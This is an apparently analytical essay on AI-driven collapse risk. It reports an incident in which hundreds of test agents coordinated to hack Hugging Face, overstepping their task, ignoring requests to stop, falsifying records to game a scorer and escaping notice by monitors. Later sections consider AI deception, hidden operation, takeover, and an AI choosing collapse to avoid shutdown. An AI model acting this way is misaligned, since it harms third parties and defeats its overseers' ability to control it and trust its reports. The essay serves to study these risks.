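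In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished 3. Ten attempts is a small sample, and if the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the newer one would still do at least this much better almost one time in five. The newer version also completed a second simulation, which includes industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed it before, so this is further evidence of progress. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* later reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed "The Last Ones", probably meaning their average progress across attempts.

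The simulation is easier than a real attack. The agent starts with access to the network, and no staff or security programs try to stop it. It is also not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it was inside, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

Defenders could make a large difference because the attack has so many steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker would succeed 60 per cent of the time if nobody tried to stop it. If defenders had a 5 per cent chance of noticing and stopping it at each step, it would succeed only 12 per cent of the time. With a 1 per cent chance per step, it would succeed 43 per cent of the time. A company's safety may therefore depend more on how often somebody acts on its alarms than on whether it has them.

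AISI also uses shorter tasks to estimate how quickly models are improving. It measures how long each task would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which models succeed 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost a sixfold increase each year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. However, only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and both models solved nearly all of those, so the test can no longer measure their limits.

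### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that did have defenders and that runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that OpenAI had been testing several of its models on 898 hacking tasks, with some of the usual safeguards turned off to measure what the models could do. The agents behind most of the attack ran on an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI never meant to release the research model.

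OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. But some of their tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents that got stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They discovered one another and set up a message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. Two of the investigators work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

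According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private collections of code. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they could read 956 stored secrets there, including credentials for a security monitoring tool. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) found no evidence that the attackers tampered with its public models and datasets.

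The agents divided up the work and did things that one agent probably could not have done alone. This makes them a modest example of Bostrom's collective form of superintelligence, although they also got in each other's way, ignored requests to stop and repeated work. The agents looked for a general way to fool the test but did not find one in the period that Wijk and colleagues studied.

### What the agents wanted

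By the time of the attack, most of the agents had already obtained the correct answers to their tasks by cheating. But they believed the automated scorer would also check whether they had reached those answers in the intended way, and they hoped data on Hugging Face would show them how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues judged that learning this mattered more to the agents than finding legitimate solutions. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were reached, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

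This is evidence that AI systems can cause harm through indifference, without malice. Agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical, then joined in because it might help the group. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent took part.

Some agents also risked failing their own tasks in order to gather information for the others. One agent assigned others to recruit volunteers for risky experiments, and these recruiters looked for agents whose runs were nearly over and persuaded them to take part. An agent that will soon stop running has little future to protect, so threats to its future would not restrain it much.

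OpenAI describes some agents that refused to take part because they considered the attack wrong. Another hesitated over doing real harm, but continued after a second agent told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. Training on human writing seems to have passed on some human scruples, but in many of these agents they gave way under slight pressure.

These agents were also a small share of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, and they were working in unusual conditions. Of the tasks discussed on the board, 93 per cent were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI later found that adding its public product's instructions and controls could make a model more than 100 times less likely to break into other systems during this test. That is a large improvement, but a company may run so many agents that even a very low rate would produce many break-ins. If one task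 in a million still led to a break-in, 100 million tasks would lead to about 100 break-ins.

The incident is much weaker evidence that an AI would cause or accept a collapse. The agents were trying to get a good score, which required the computers running the test to keep working. Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and relied heavily on often unreliable AI systems to read more than a thousand very long records. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7 per cent of these records, though the falsifications the investigators found were small tests intended to fool the scorer.

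Models from developers other than OpenAI have done this too. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have said their models broke into real systems during testing. AISI has also described unsanctioned behaviour by agents in its own exercise, which covered seven models and 122 runs.

### How people found and stopped the attack

OpenAI missed several chances to prevent the attack. Agents had set up an earlier message board in May, and one of the company's teams saw an agent using it later that month. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the board, but those on call advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later, the agents' activity crashed the internal service that hosted the board. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the crash did not realise the board existed. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board, and restarted its tests on 7 July. By the next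 day, the agents had made a new board.

Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. An AI system that sorts through its security alerts connected several suspicious signals. Hugging Face staff closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials, and they had cut the agents off by 13 July. They then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which would usually take days. OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity on its own systems until 19 July, 68 days after the first message on the earlier board, and linked it to Hugging Face the next day.

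The defenders also had some luck. Early on 12 July, many of the agents' runs ended at about the same time, including those of all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified, and the investigators do not know why. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, before the company had fully shut the agents out. An AI that could restart its own copies would not have this weakness.

OpenAI had software that reads its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not using it on these tests. The company says that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Much of the defence's weakness therefore came from neglect, as it did when Japanese police left samples from Aum Shinrikyo's building untested. But this monitoring works only while agents write down their plans. These agents tried hard to falsify records of their actions, but seemed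 not to think of hiding their reasoning.

One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack “a major warning shot” and said it might be the last one we get. OpenAI also calls the attack a warning shot.

### Whether defence will win

Some people expect AI to eventually make software much safer. They point out that computers have become harder to break into since the 1970s. They think a knowledgeable teenager might have been able to interfere with military telephone networks then. Programs that once ran with full control of a machine now have fewer privileges, and most install security updates automatically. Brokers offered about $2 million in 2020 for a way to break into an iPhone without any action by its owner, and about $5 million by 2025, which suggests that such flaws had become harder to find.

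On this view, AI will help defenders more than attackers. A company can search its own software for flaws and fix those it finds before releasing the code. Defenders as a group also have more computing power than attackers. Many of the remaining flaws are in old code, which AI agents could eventually rewrite, proving mathematically that the most important parts work as intended. A few years might be painful, but after that attackers would run out of flaws to use.

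A two-week exercise at AISI provides some evidence for this. AISI used several leading models to look for security flaws in a test copy of its own research platform. It found and fixed several real ones, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. The result is encouraging, but it also means that an institute with many security specialists had overlooked a serious flaw until a model helped to find it.

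The rising price of iPhone flaws is imperfect evidence that they are becoming scarcer, because prices also rise when buyers have more money. These prices also date from a period when people found most flaws themselves. If AI can find flaws cheaply, past prices are a poor guide to how scarce they will be.

A flaw can remain dangerous for months after somebody repairs it, because every organisation that uses the software has to install the repair. Some hospitals and factories put this off because it means stopping equipment they need. Suppose that half of the machines still exposed install a repair every 30 days. If attackers need 90 days to exploit the flaw, one machine in eight is still exposed when they do. If AI cuts that to one day, 98 per cent are. Finding flaws faster therefore helps defenders only if they can also install repairs faster. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents identified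 a recently disclosed flaw in a machine that their own test environment ran on.

Safety rules can also hold back defenders. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but these refused because they could not distinguish its investigators from attackers. It had to use GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone, including attackers, can download and run. The Decoder reports that open-weight models are about seven months behind the best closed ones on AISI's simulated attacks, though AISI regards this estimate as uncertain because it has only a few simulations. If that gap lasts, defenders will have well under a year to use each new ability before almost anyone can have it.

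The most capable models may already threaten well-defended systems. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" in cyber capability, the highest level in its safety framework. None of its earlier models had reached that level. In the 2025 version of the framework, it is reserved for models that can, without human help, find and use serious unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal. The rating is OpenAI's own judgement, and a high rating also advertises a model's strength.

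Defenders may still win in software that large companies maintain carefully. They will probably take much longer to secure old equipment that nobody has updated for years, including some of the machines that supply water and power.

### How much damage software failures have done

Bringing down civilisation would take much more than breaking into a computer. Civilisation has survived three large failures since 2017. In June 2017, a destructive program called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, and Western governments blamed Russian military intelligence. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed computers running Windows. In April 2025, rising voltages set off a chain of shutdowns that cut power across mainland Spain and Portugal, and investigators found no sign of a cyberattack.

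| Event | Extent | Estimated loss | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya | Companies in more than 60 countries | More than $10 billion | Ten days to reinstall the shipping company Maersk's computers; longer at some other firms |
| CrowdStrike outage | About 8.5 million computers | $5.4 billion for large US companies | About 97 per cent of computers within a week |
| Iberian blackout | More than 50 million people | About €1.6 billion in Spain | About 16 hours to restore the grid |

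The loss estimates, from the White House, the insurer Parametrix and Spain's main employers' federation, are all rough. Even so, the world economy produced $10 billion in a little over an hour in 2017. Bostrom's economic threshold for devastation is a loss of more than half of global output for over a decade, which would be about 40,000 times that amount.

A two-week power cut, however, does far more than 14 times the harm of a one-day cut, because backup generators run out of fuel, water pumps stop and food spoils. Reports linked at least seven deaths to the Iberian blackout, which lasted less than a day. Whether a failure leads to collapse depends mainly on whether repairs finish before essential supplies run out.

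In all three cases, people could repair the damage without anyone interfering. CrowdStrike withdrew its update after 78 minutes. Spain restarted its grid partly with electricity from France and Morocco. Maersk rebuilt its network with the help of a copy of essential data in Ghana, which survived because a power cut had disconnected the computer holding it. A hostile AI could attack many countries at once and keep attacking while they tried to recover. But it would then have to beat defenders who knew they were under attack, and many of them could disconnect their most important machines.

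People also managed without computers for a while. Maersk lost nearly all of its office computers but said it still handled about 80 per cent of its usual volume, with staff improvising by hand. Unless it caused a false alarm that led to nuclear war, an attack through software alone could bring down civilisation only by defeating this kind of improvisation in many essential services for weeks or months, and no known attack has come close to doing that.

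### Why linked systems might fail together

Small losses in the past would be less reassuring if civilisation were becoming more fragile. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, David Manheim suggests that if technology keeps developing indefinitely, systems will become so fragile that a shock large enough to cause complete collapse will be almost certain to come. No single invention has to be dangerous for this to happen. In Bostrom's image of inventions as balls drawn from an urn, white (beneficial) and grey (mixed) balls could together ruin civilisation without a black (catastrophic) one.

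Manheim starts with a system that stops if any part fails. The risk adds up across parts as it does across people in Bostrom's argument about dangerous technologies. If 100 parts each independently have a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, the system has a 63 per cent chance of failing. A farm once needed a family, a blacksmith and some draught animals, and could often borrow from its neighbours. A modern farm may need satellites, computer chips and remote servers, and a failure in any of these can affect thousands of farms at once.

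For such failures to cause a collapse, three conditions have to hold:

- Societies come to depend on complex systems that they cannot replace with simpler ones, perhaps because the old equipment and skills have gone.
- Failures are rare enough for people to keep adding complexity until they can no longer maintain or replace what they have built.
- One failure sets off others, or many systems depend on the same thing and fail together.

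The third condition makes the greatest difference. Suppose five essential services each have a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given week. If their failures are independent, the chance that all five fail in the same week is one in ten billion. If all five rely on the same supplier, and it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing that week, the chance that they all fail is at least one in a thousand. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, car makers discovered that their suppliers of metallic paint all bought pigment from one factory, which had shut down. The CrowdStrike outage similarly hit organisations that had little in common except that they had installed the same program.

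Manheim thinks companies will spend too little on preventing such failures. A company can lose no more than it owns, so it has no financial reason to prevent harm to society beyond that amount. Moderate spending might make matters worse by preventing the small failures that would have revealed a larger weakness.

The hypothesis has serious gaps. It covers an indefinite period, over which even a tiny yearly risk adds up to near certainty, so we can learn little from it about this century. Failures like NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage also happen often enough to warn people, which counts against the second condition. Manheim points out that modern computer networks are not fragile in this way, because engineers designed them to keep working when parts fail. But he adds that engineers prepare for the faults they expect, so an attacker can look for ones they did not.

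A more capable mind might matter most here, because it could read far more contracts, manuals and code than any person and might notice a shared dependence that the companies involved had missed. Defenders could use the same kind of AI to find it first, though no single company may have the authority or the money to remove a weakness shared by a whole industry. Bostrom's proposal to watch for dangerous people would not help with failures that have no culprit. Manheim recommends investing in technologies that make systems more resilient.

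He also doubts that people will always be able to step in when machines fail. He cites a warning by Richard Danzig, who led the study of Aum Shinrikyo, that automation increasingly leaves humans out of decisions. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Power company staff drove to the substations and restored it by hand within about six hours, because the switches still worked manually and staff still knew how to use them.

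## RAND's study of extinction: what a hostile AI would need

Ukraine's power companies recovered quickly because their staff were alive and knew what to do. An AI that wanted to destroy humanity for good would have to stop everyone capable of rebuilding. In May 2025, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which examines whether any AI could cause human extinction.

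Vermeer had been more worried about pandemics and nuclear war than about AI. He explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely scattered. They then tried to refute it by working out how an AI might exploit nuclear war, pathogens or climate change. They considered only whether an AI could succeed if it tried, and they left out the collapse of civilisation because they were studying only extinction.

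One convincing scenario would refute such a hypothesis. Three unconvincing ones would not prove it, because a fourth might work.

### Nuclear war, pathogens and heat

The team considered three ways AI might lead to nuclear war. A government could give AI a role in launch decisions, AI could deceive the people who make those decisions, or it could break into the systems that control the weapons. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team's conclusion that there was “no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction”. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, Vermeer expects some people to survive. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland.

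The team could not rule out pathogens as a cause of extinction, but could not tell whether they were a likely one. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. He thinks somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone infected. The main obstacle would be communities that cut themselves off when the pandemic began, because the AI would have to find and kill them separately.

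The figure of 800,000 survivors is less reassuring if they are spread evenly, because a city of a million would have about 100 and a village of 500 would probably have none. The species would have a much better chance if whole communities escaped infection, so isolation matters even more to the argument.

Climate change came closest to refuting the hypothesis. The team did not think ordinary carbon dioxide emissions could kill everyone, but some industrial gases trap far more heat and stay in the air for centuries. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes of these gases, less than the mass of plastic the world makes each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable for people. The report calls this a true extinction threat that could falsify the hypothesis, although The Sociable notes that the team could not say how AI would help bring it about.

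Production on that scale would be very hard to hide. In 2018, scientists monitoring the air reported that emissions of one banned CFC had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. At that rate, releasing 300 million tonnes would take about 23,000 years. The physical danger may be real, but to produce that much, an AI would need a government's protection or enough power to ignore governments.

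### What collapse would require

The team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction, and that without any one of them it would fail. If the AI's actions only had to cause collapse, the requirements would be weaker:

| What extinction would require | Would collapse require it? |
|---|---|
| The objective of causing extinction | No. Collapse could be a side effect, a mistake or the result of a war |
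| Control over key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants | Partly. Influence over the people who control them might be enough |
| The ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection | Probably, but only until the damage was spreading on its own |
| The ability to keep running without human maintainers | No, unless the AI wanted to outlast the collapse |

The last requirement matters most. To cause extinction, an AI would have to keep hunting down survivors after society had collapsed and nobody was left to repair its computers. An AI that sought only collapse would not need to keep running after that point.

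The team's finding that extinction could not happen by accident also depends on the three methods of extinction they chose to study. An AI could kill everyone as a side effect of gathering energy, as Soares describes, but that would take far greater control over the physical world than a modestly superhuman AI is likely to have at first.

### Famine after a nuclear war

The death toll from a nuclear war matters for collapse even if some people survive. Most of the deaths might come from hunger. Smoke from burning cities could rise high into the atmosphere and block sunlight for years, an effect called nuclear winter. In 2022, Lili Xia and colleagues combined simulations of the climate, crops and fisheries to estimate how many people the remaining food could support if countries stopped trading it. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of possible causes of extinction, cites their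 estimates of more than 2 billion deaths from a war between India and Pakistan and more than 5 billion from one between the United States and Russia.

Both figures are well above Bostrom's threshold for deaths in a devastation, which is 15 per cent of the world's population, or about 1.2 billion people. But they depend heavily on how much smoke reaches the upper atmosphere. Xia and colleagues estimate that their largest war would directly kill 360 million people, or between 4 and 5 per cent of humanity. With little smoke, even that war might not pass the threshold for deaths, although the economic damage could still be enough to meet Bostrom's definition.

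Researchers disagree about how much smoke would rise high into the air. Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated a war between India and Pakistan and found that the fires would produce less soot and send less of it that high. Critics replied that the simulated area contained much less to burn than a dense South Asian city. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, a study of how to feed people after such a disaster, lists further uncertainties, including how many cities would burn and how far industry and trade would keep working. In 2025, the US National Academies reviewed the evidence in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, which found large gaps at every step from the explosions to the effects on society and did not settle which side is right.

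The death toll also depends on what survivors do. Some foods need little sunlight, and governments could share out their stocks or prepare alternatives in advance. The estimate of 5 billion deaths is therefore a serious warning based on one set of assumptions, not a forecast. It is still enough to show that RAND's reassurance about nuclear weapons does not extend to collapse, because civilisation could collapse even if some people lived through the war. The main protection against collapse would then be human control over the weapons.

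### When essential workers stay at home

A pandemic could also cause collapse long before it killed 99.99 per cent of people. RAND has separately studied how to prevent a severe outbreak from causing a chain of failures by protecting what it calls the vital workforce, the people who keep health care, transport, water and energy going. Fear could keep many of these workers at home even if they were well.

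A service can fail suddenly as absences rise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a power station has 20 qualified operators and needs 12 of them. If each has a 30 per cent chance of being absent, the station has enough staff 89 per cent of the time. If the chance rises to 50 per cent, it has enough only 25 per cent of the time. Similar absences in water, transport and fuel supply could reinforce one another, because each service depends on the others.

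But high death tolls have not always ended civilisations. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, yet kingdoms, towns and the Church survived. Most Europeans then grew their own food, whereas a modern city depends on deliveries it cannot replace. Modern countries do, however, have vaccines, respirators and far better knowledge of how disease spreads. Nobody knows how many deaths would cause a lasting collapse today, and the number probably depends on which workers are lost, and how quickly, more than on the total.

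Collapse could also be a step towards extinction. The RAND team pointed out that even a viable group of survivors would be far more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. They also noted that methods that would not cause extinction on their own might do so together, for example if nuclear weapons destroyed places that a disease had missed.

### What a study of known methods leaves out

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that campaigns on such risks, objects in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that RAND's team gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three known methods. It thinks the team was trying to predict the plans of a mind much cleverer than their own. Such predictions can miss a serious threat, as a Mexica strategist who studied Spanish horses and cannon would have missed smallpox.

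The objection is correct, but it includes no example of a fourth method. One reader replied that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools, and that the critics should offer at least one example the team had overlooked. The RAND study is good evidence about three dangers that experts already consider serious, but little evidence about unknown ones. How far it should reassure us therefore depends on how much of the danger we thought came from those three.

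The Observatory's second objection is that an AI could take control without killing many people. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. Once in control, an AI could take as long as it liked to bring about extinction. However, Germany already had an army fighting in the country and could bomb more cities. An AI would first have to acquire comparable force, or persuade people that it had. The example also concerns takeover rather than extinction, and a conqueror who wins with so few deaths has a working country to run and little reason to ruin it.

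Vermeer argues against halting AI development because people would lose its benefits to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. The study alone cannot settle that question, because a full comparison of AI's risks and benefits would have to include collapse, which is easier to cause than extinction. He also recommends having fewer nuclear weapons, restricting the strongest heat-trapping chemicals and watching for pandemics, which would all help against collapse as well.

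### Whether anyone can test the claim

Unknown methods always remain possible, so Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson ask in *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) whether science can examine the claim at all. They discuss the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction, but take no position on whether it is true.

The argument RAND analyses has four steps. First, people cannot state everything they value precisely enough to build it into a goal. Second, an agent with an imperfect goal has reason to take its surroundings apart for resources. Third, humans cannot survive if the agent takes enough of those surroundings apart. Fourth, a sufficiently powerful agent will find a way around any restrictions, for instance by using people, copying itself, tampering with the restrictions or doing something nobody foresaw.

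The obvious experiment is to build such an agent, but nobody should do that unless they already know it is safe. The alternative is a theoretical model, but Kovarik and colleagues show that a useful one would have to include every step of the argument. A boat-racing game in which the boat can crash is no use, because nothing in it represents the end of humanity. A model of the Earth built in the computer game Minecraft could include people and things to dismantle, but it might give the agent no way around its restrictions. The model would also have to be roughly accurate, and simple enough for experts to work out what the agent would do. Including every step and making the model accurate both add complexity, so a model that does both may be too complex to solve. In that case, current methods could not show whether the danger is real.

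Because of this difficulty, supporters cannot treat the lack of a refutation as evidence, nor can critics treat the lack of a demonstration as reassurance. The difficulty is less severe for the claim about collapse, because Kovarik and colleagues assume an agent with unlimited power to pursue its goal, whereas the mind in that claim is only modestly superhuman. They also allow that researchers might learn something by splitting the problem into simpler parts. AISI's simulated networks and the trial with laboratory novices are tests of this kind, but each covers only part of a possible route to collapse, and nobody can safely test a whole one.

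### Hundreds of millions of ordinary minds

Holden Karnofsky, who has directed grants for research on AI risk, thinks AI could defeat humanity without being more intelligent than people. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, he imagines a system that can do anything a person working remotely could do. Training such a system would take much more computing power than running it, so its developer could use the same computing power to run a great many copies.

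His figures come from a forecast by Ajeya Cotra. He assumes that training takes 10^30 basic calculations and that one copy needs 10^14 per second. The computing used for training would therefore be enough to run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Google, and between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers.

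These inputs are very uncertain, but the conclusion can hold despite large errors. If each copy needed 100 times as much computing, there would still be about 3 million of them, more than the number of people in the US armed forces and their reserves. Karnofsky also answers Grace's point that human power comes mostly from society, because his AIs would form a society of their own.

Karnofsky's argument depends much less on exploitability than the others do. He believes civilisation is fairly robust, since it has come through world wars without seeming close to collapse. His AIs would defeat it by outnumbering people and acquiring comparable resources, so they would not need a hidden weakness that was easy to exploit.

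The weakest part of his argument is the assumption that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and would cooperate to do it. He openly sets aside the question of why they would. The attack on Hugging Face gives the assumption some support, since hundreds of agents did join forces against their instructions. But those agents came from one developer, worked badly together and were pursuing a test score. That is very different from AIs built by rival companies acting together for years. If the AIs did not cooperate, some of them could help people detect and stop the others.

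Karnofsky also has to explain why people would not just turn off the computers. He suggests that the AIs would use deception, threats or honest offers to recruit human allies, who would rent property and servers where the AIs could operate in secret. The AIs might also make a company's servers appear to be doing normal work. The records that OpenAI's agents falsified show that small deceptions of this kind are possible, but not that AIs could hide a large workforce that uses a lot of electricity.

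### Intelligence also needs resources

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that very high intelligence alone does not show that an AI would endanger humanity. A system's power also depends on its freedom to act, its tools and money, the decisions people let it make, and how well it works with other systems and people. The same model can have a far greater effect when it runs a company's payments than when it answers questions. A less intelligent system could therefore do more harm than a more intelligent one with little access.

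Sienicki and Sienicki allow that some disasters might not require all of these. One action might set off failures that continue without any AI directing them, if the system it strikes is fragile enough. They also say that an AI could be dangerous without being superintelligent, but that nobody has shown that a moderately capable one could cause a permanent catastrophe. Anyone who claims that it could has to explain how the harm would start, why it would spread, why safeguards would fail and why people could not recover.

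They express the importance of recovery with a formula. Let *C* be a civilisation-scale catastrophe caused partly by AI. Let *E* be a permanent outcome, meaning extinction, irreversible collapse or a lasting loss of human control. If *Q* is the chance of avoiding every such outcome once *C* has happened, then:

*P*(*E*) = *P*(*C*) × (1 − *Q*) + *P*(*E* without *C*)

Suppose *C* has a 10 per cent chance of happening, *Q* is 95 per cent and the last term is zero. The chance of a permanent outcome is then 0.5 per cent. Halving the chance of catastrophe would reduce it to 0.25 per cent, while raising *Q* to 98 per cent would reduce it to 0.2 per cent. Food stocks, spare parts and people who can run equipment by hand may therefore protect our long-term future as much as preventing some attacks would, though they would not save the people killed in the catastrophe.

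Most of these conclusions are well supported because they are cautious. Accident research has long shown that access and connections between systems matter as much as the ability of any one part. Sienicki and Sienicki offer a way to organise the argument, but they report no new measurements and don't estimate the danger. An intelligent agent may also acquire the resources it lacks, as Cortés did by finding allies, so its starting with few resources offers only partial protection.

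### Why an AI would destroy the industry it runs on

An AI that depends on human workers would normally harm itself by killing them or ruining their industries. The Sociable quotes the RAND team as saying that the infrastructure AI now relies on “would almost certainly shut down” once enough people had died.

Another exception, besides an AI with no use for a future, is one that expects people to shut it down anyway. Suppose it thinks it has a 2 per cent chance of reaching its goal if it does nothing, and 5 per cent if it causes a collapse and runs for a while on what is left. It would choose collapse, although it would probably still fail to reach its goal. Developers might reduce this danger by promising to store retired systems instead of deleting them, but only if the AI believed the promise and thought storage would help it reach its goal.

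Such an AI might last longer than expected. If it had electricity and a tenth of its working computers failed each year without replacement, half would still work after six and a half years. Solar panels can last for decades. A small, well-supplied site could therefore keep some copies running after the surrounding economy had failed, as long as something could make basic repairs and nobody attacked the site.

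Growing or lasting indefinitely would be much harder. New chips require mines, chemical plants and extremely precise machines whose parts come from thousands of suppliers. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in 2024, while more than 3 billion people have jobs. Most of those robots were built for a narrow range of tasks. Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of digital workers could design a factory, but they would need people or far more capable robots to build it.

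An AI will depend on people until machines can maintain power stations, make chips and repair one another without human help. Nobody can reliably predict when that will happen. It could happen gradually, as companies replace workers with robots for ordinary commercial reasons. People would then lose one of their protections without being attacked.

But an AI with its own industry would also have less reason to cause a collapse. Its factories would share roads, power lines and suppliers with everybody else's until it built separate ones, and by then it might be strong enough to ignore or control people. Causing a collapse would make most sense while the AI could manage without human industry but people could still threaten it, and that period could be short.

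A patient AI that needed people might prefer to gain influence slowly, while the power stations kept running. Moon, who co-wrote the extinction study, has since worked with Benjamin Boudreaux on a model of how people could gradually lose the ability to set and pursue their own goals. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux says there might be no clear moment when this happened, because each step could feel like a convenience.
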